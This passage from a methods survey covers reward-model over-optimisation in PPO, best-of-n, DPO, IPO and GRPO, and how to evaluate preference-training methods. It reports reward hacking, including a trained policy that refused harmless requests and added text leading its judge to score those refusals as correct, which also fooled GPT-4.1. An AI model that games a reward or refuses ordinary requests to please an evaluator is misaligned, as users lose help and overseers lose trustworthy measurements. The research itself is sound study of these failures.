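of that amount. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, and the gold reward keeps rising however hard one optimises. For it to fall, the proxy must make worse errors on responses unlike those in its training data. A proxy might learn, for example, that longer answers are better, which holds for the answers it has seen but not for ones three times as long. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to errors of this kind.

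Their results also affect how to compare methods. PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ sampling did for the same rise in proxy score, so KL divergence does not measure how much a method has optimised the proxy. A method whose gold reward peaks at a higher KL may simply move further from the initial policy for the same improvement. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward avoids this problem, and on that plot PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. Plotting reward against KL is still the right way to judge how well a method optimises the KL-regularised objective.

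Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not increase the gold reward at a given KL. It only made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as early stopping. This result may depend heavily on the settings.

### How many comparisons the proxy needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy has learned from $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL budget of $K$ nats, its average gain is at most

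$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller of the two terms, moving further from the reference policy can help. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the labels do not contain enough information to support a larger gain, and going further risks over-optimisation.

The experiments varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold reward was close to linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is not fully settled. With either form, extra labels bring rapidly diminishing returns. If the peak is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

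The pattern also held when labels were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model and contradicted the gold ranking in 33.6% of pairs. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses that the starting policy had generated. They did not train a policy, which could have produced new responses that exploit the proxy, and they did not test the law on human preferences.

If the law carries over to training, the best KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundredfold increase would raise it by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. If a study tunes its regularisation on a small sample of the comparisons and keeps that setting for the full set, training may therefore stop too early, and it may stop earlier for one method than for another.

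### Over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it over-optimises in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which has a hinge loss, each at seven regularisation strengths. In place of the gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

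With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with weak regularisation often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model started to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest hardly over-optimised with IPO. IPO reached lower KL at the same regularisation setting, so part of its apparent resistance to over-optimisation may come from changing the model less.

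Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these curves with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but about as well as a quadratic in $d$, the form that applied to best-of-$n$ sampling. The curves are therefore not evidence for either of these last two formulas over the other.

Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly was useful for predicting the win rate. A team therefore cannot find the peak from its training statistics and has to measure the gold reward at several checkpoints. Comparing methods only at the end of training may put one near its peak against another well past its own.

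Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the losses leave the policy under-constrained, the same weakness that lets DPO raise the probability of responses that no pair covers. Their gold standard is also a judge, with a judge's biases. They checked one obvious possible cause, response length, by adding a length penalty, but the win rate still rose and fell.

### When the gold standard is a judge

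*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a model used as the gold standard can fail. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges first wrote an analysis, which they had learned to do from the gold judge's analyses. The team then used GRPO to train policies against the smaller judges.

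Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge over-optimised. The training judge's scores climbed towards 9 while the gold judge's scores fell. A larger judge only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. These policies had improved by the standard that Gao and colleagues introduced.

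The team then read 100 responses from a policy based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy consistently refused harmless requests and added text that led the judge to accept the refusal as correct. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this behaviour did not help.

The same policy's responses also misled a judge it had never trained against. On the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. This win rate ranked the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, above Gemini 2.5. Policies trained from the two other starting models scored much lower there, so the result may depend on the starting model.

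The small judges' agreement with the gold judge did not predict how well they worked as training rewards. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet gold reward fell for policies trained against the larger judge and rose for those trained against the smaller one. Agreement is measured on a fixed set of responses, so it is little help in predicting what happens once training pushes a policy toward responses that the judge overrates.

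The reasoning judges had probably learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a trick that worked on one also worked on the other. When the team trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's analyses, the policies could no longer raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues had warned that reward models may share errors, which would make results from a synthetic set-up misleading. They also noted that their set-up could not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In the judge experiment, that mismatch accounted for most of the apparent success, and finding it required reading the responses.

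### Testing a learned reward against a checker

A researcher can avoid a neural gold standard by training a proxy on a checker's labels and keeping the checker as the gold reward. Singhal and colleagues used this setup and found that their reward model's accuracy fell towards chance during training. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use it to measure how reliable a learned scorer remains as selection gets stronger.

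The smallest task is to find a hidden program of four steps, each drawn from six operations such as adding 1, doubling or squaring. The gold reward is the share of eight input-output examples that a candidate program reproduces when run. The learned scorer predicts this reward without running the program, using the program's length and the operations and pairs of operations it contains. It is trained on 1,000 scored programs per task.

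For each task, they drew $N$ random programs and let either the scorer or the checker choose the best. They define soundness as

$$\mathrm{Snd}@N = \frac{\text{average gold reward of the scorer's choice}}{\text{average gold reward of the checker's choice}}$$

With only one candidate ($N = 1$), there is no choice to make, so soundness is 1.00 by definition. It fell to 0.64 with 16 candidates, 0.40 with 128, 0.31 with 512 and 0.13 with 2,048. As $N$ rose from 1 to 2,048, the checker's choice improved from 0.079 to 0.831, while the scorer's choice improved until about $N = 512$ and then fell back to 0.104.

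At the strongest selection, the scorer still chose slightly better programs than a random draw would, but it captured very little of the available gain. Subtracting the starting reward of 0.079 from both averages gives a share of about 3% instead of 13%. Adding a constant to every reward would also change this ratio without changing which programs the scorer chose, so it is safer to report both averages as well as the ratio.

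A larger replication with about ten billion possible programs gave a milder result. The soundness of a simple scorer fell from 0.94 to 0.32 at $N = 4{,}096$, but its choices only stopped improving and did not get worse. A stronger scorer kept finding better programs throughout, though its soundness fell to 0.59. The paper reports a failed prediction that the simple scorer would collapse here too.

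Language-model judges that scored Python programs without running them were also less sound when there were more candidates. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, soundness on MBPP fell from 0.84 with two candidates to 0.73 with 32. With the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82, which could be due to chance.

The most useful experiment for someone comparing training methods used GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All four runs used the same Python problems and differed only in the reward.

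| Reward during training | Score from the training reward | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Learned scorer, updated with a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Learned scorer, updated by running 10% of programs | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Running every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The run with the highest training reward produced by far the worst programs. Its test score had reached 0.617 earlier in training, but a team watching only the training reward would have seen steady progress and missed the later collapse. Updating the scorer every 25 steps prevented most of the collapse, and true labels helped more than a judge's labels. Each row is a single run, so the gap between 0.288 and 0.397 is much less certain than the collapse in the first row.

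A test like this can also compare methods such as DPO, IPO and GRPO. Training each on labels from the same flawed scorer and evaluating them with the checker would show which method's performance drops least when the reward is wrong. The answer might depend on the scorer, since its errors could affect one method more than another, so it would be better to use two or three different scorers.

### What checkable tasks leave out

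A checker is precise because it applies a rule written in advance, but nobody has such a rule for much of what people ask of a chat model.

**Taste.** Readers want different things from a joke or a poem, and a line they enjoy at first can become tiresome when reread. A program can confirm that a sonnet has fourteen lines and the right rhymes, but two sonnets that pass may differ greatly in quality. A checkable task can show that a method learns whatever the labels reward, but not that it will learn a quality the labels reflect only faintly, as is usually the case with taste.

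**Disagreement between raters.** Two people who compare the same pair of responses typically agree between 60% and 75% of the time. An agreement rate of 65% could mean that everyone shares the same preferences but makes random mistakes, with each person choosing the better response about 77% of the time. It could also mean that nobody makes mistakes, but 77% of people always want short answers and 23% always want long ones.

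The pooled labels look the same in both cases, so DPO learns the same policy from them. With $\beta = 0.1$, unlimited labels and a starting policy that writes both kinds of answer equally often, the trained policy writes the short answer almost every time. This suits everyone if the minority votes were mistakes, but if they were real preferences, almost a quarter of users get the answer they like less. In an experiment with one gold reward and Bradley-Terry labels, minority votes are mistakes by definition, so this policy would count as a success.

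Testers can build real disagreement into a synthetic task by giving groups of simulated raters different reward functions. Reporting the results separately for each group would then show whether a method serves the majority at the minority's expense.

Majority preferences can form cycles. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C from best to worst as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function fits these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. A checker that gives each response a number cannot produce such a cycle.

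If the three pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry model fits best when it gives all three responses the same reward. DPO would then leave their relative odds unchanged, even though each comparison has a clear majority. Win rates also become hard to interpret. With C as the baseline, B wins 67% of votes and A wins 33%, yet A beats B by two votes to one in a direct comparison.

For this reason, Feuer and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as a possible source of error, but they do not measure how often cycles occur among real responses. If cycles are rare, a single reward is a reasonable approximation. A program can create cycles for a test by labelling each pair according to the majority vote of three checkers, for instance for length, target words and tone. Such a task has no gold reward, so researchers would have to compare the trained policies directly with one another.

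**Open-ended quality.** A program can check some features of an essay, such as its length, its quotations and whether it mentions the required facts. It takes judgement to decide how much each feature should count and whether the argument is coherent. Adding up the checks with fixed weights gives an exact score, but the choice of weights is still a matter of opinion, and the policy will exploit it.

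A reference answer can make a judge somewhat more like a checker. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave judges a good response to each prompt, mostly written by GPT-4o, and instructions on how to use it. Averaged over 11 judges and five datasets with human labels, accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 72.3% for a standard prompt. Some of this gain came from better instructions, because their own prompt without the reference reached 73.7%. The judges also agreed with one another more often, on 81.4% of pairs instead of 76.6%.

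Judging against a reference answer works best when most good answers resemble each other. The instructions tell the judge to discourage material that goes beyond the reference, which is sensible for a factual question but would count against an original story. Shared references can also make judges agree on the wrong answer, so higher agreement alone is not evidence of better judgement.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

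Papers on preference methods often make several claims at once, and the three kinds of evaluation support different ones.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser works: it obtains more of a given reward | A checkable task, with separately tuned methods, several seeds and, where possible, the best achievable policy for comparison | A judge's win rate, since the gain may come from the judge's biases |
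| The method resists a flawed reward | A gold reward separate from the training reward, with both measured at many checkpoints and responses read by people | The reward model's accuracy on fixed responses, or a single score at the end of training |
| Users will prefer the result | Blind comparisons by the intended users on their own requests, with checks on facts and safety | A checkable task alone, or a judge that nobody has compared with those users |

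A fixed reward model is most useful for testing the claim about flawed rewards when the prompts must be realistic and no checker exists. It should come from a different model family than the proxy and preferably be trained on different data, so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses. For the claim about users, a judge can extend a small human study to many more prompts once its agreement with the people in that study is known. It can also narrow twenty variants to three before anyone pays for human comparisons.

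Many papers need evidence for more than one of these claims, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* is a good example of how to collect it. Han and colleagues tested their rule for choosing pairs on a sequence of tasks, each lacking a control that the previous one had.

The first experiments used a tabular task, in which the policy is a list of probabilities, one for each possible response. The task satisfied every assumption in the theory, and it was possible to measure exactly how far each trained policy fell short of the best one. A related task added prompts and described each response by a few numerical features, so what the policy learned about one prompt could affect its answers to others.

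The team next used the film-review task from the original DPO paper. A real language model satisfies the theory's assumptions only approximately, and nobody can compute its best policy. But the sentiment classifier supplied an explicit reward, so the team could still plot reward against KL.

The last task, dialogue, used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a pool of 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. No explicit reward was available. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' responses, sampled at three temperatures, with the preferred responses in the dataset.

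The rule did better than the simple alternatives at every stage. If it had failed, the order of the tasks would also have helped to locate the cause. Failure on the tabular task would have pointed to a mistake in the theory or the code, using very little compute. Success there followed by failure on film reviews would have suggested that the theory's assumptions do not hold for language models. Failure only on dialogue might have come from noisier labels, a less suitable dataset or a biased judge, and telling these apart would have taken further experiments.

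The dialogue results depend on GPT-4.1's judgements, so they do not establish that users would prefer the responses. Showing that would also require people to compare them.
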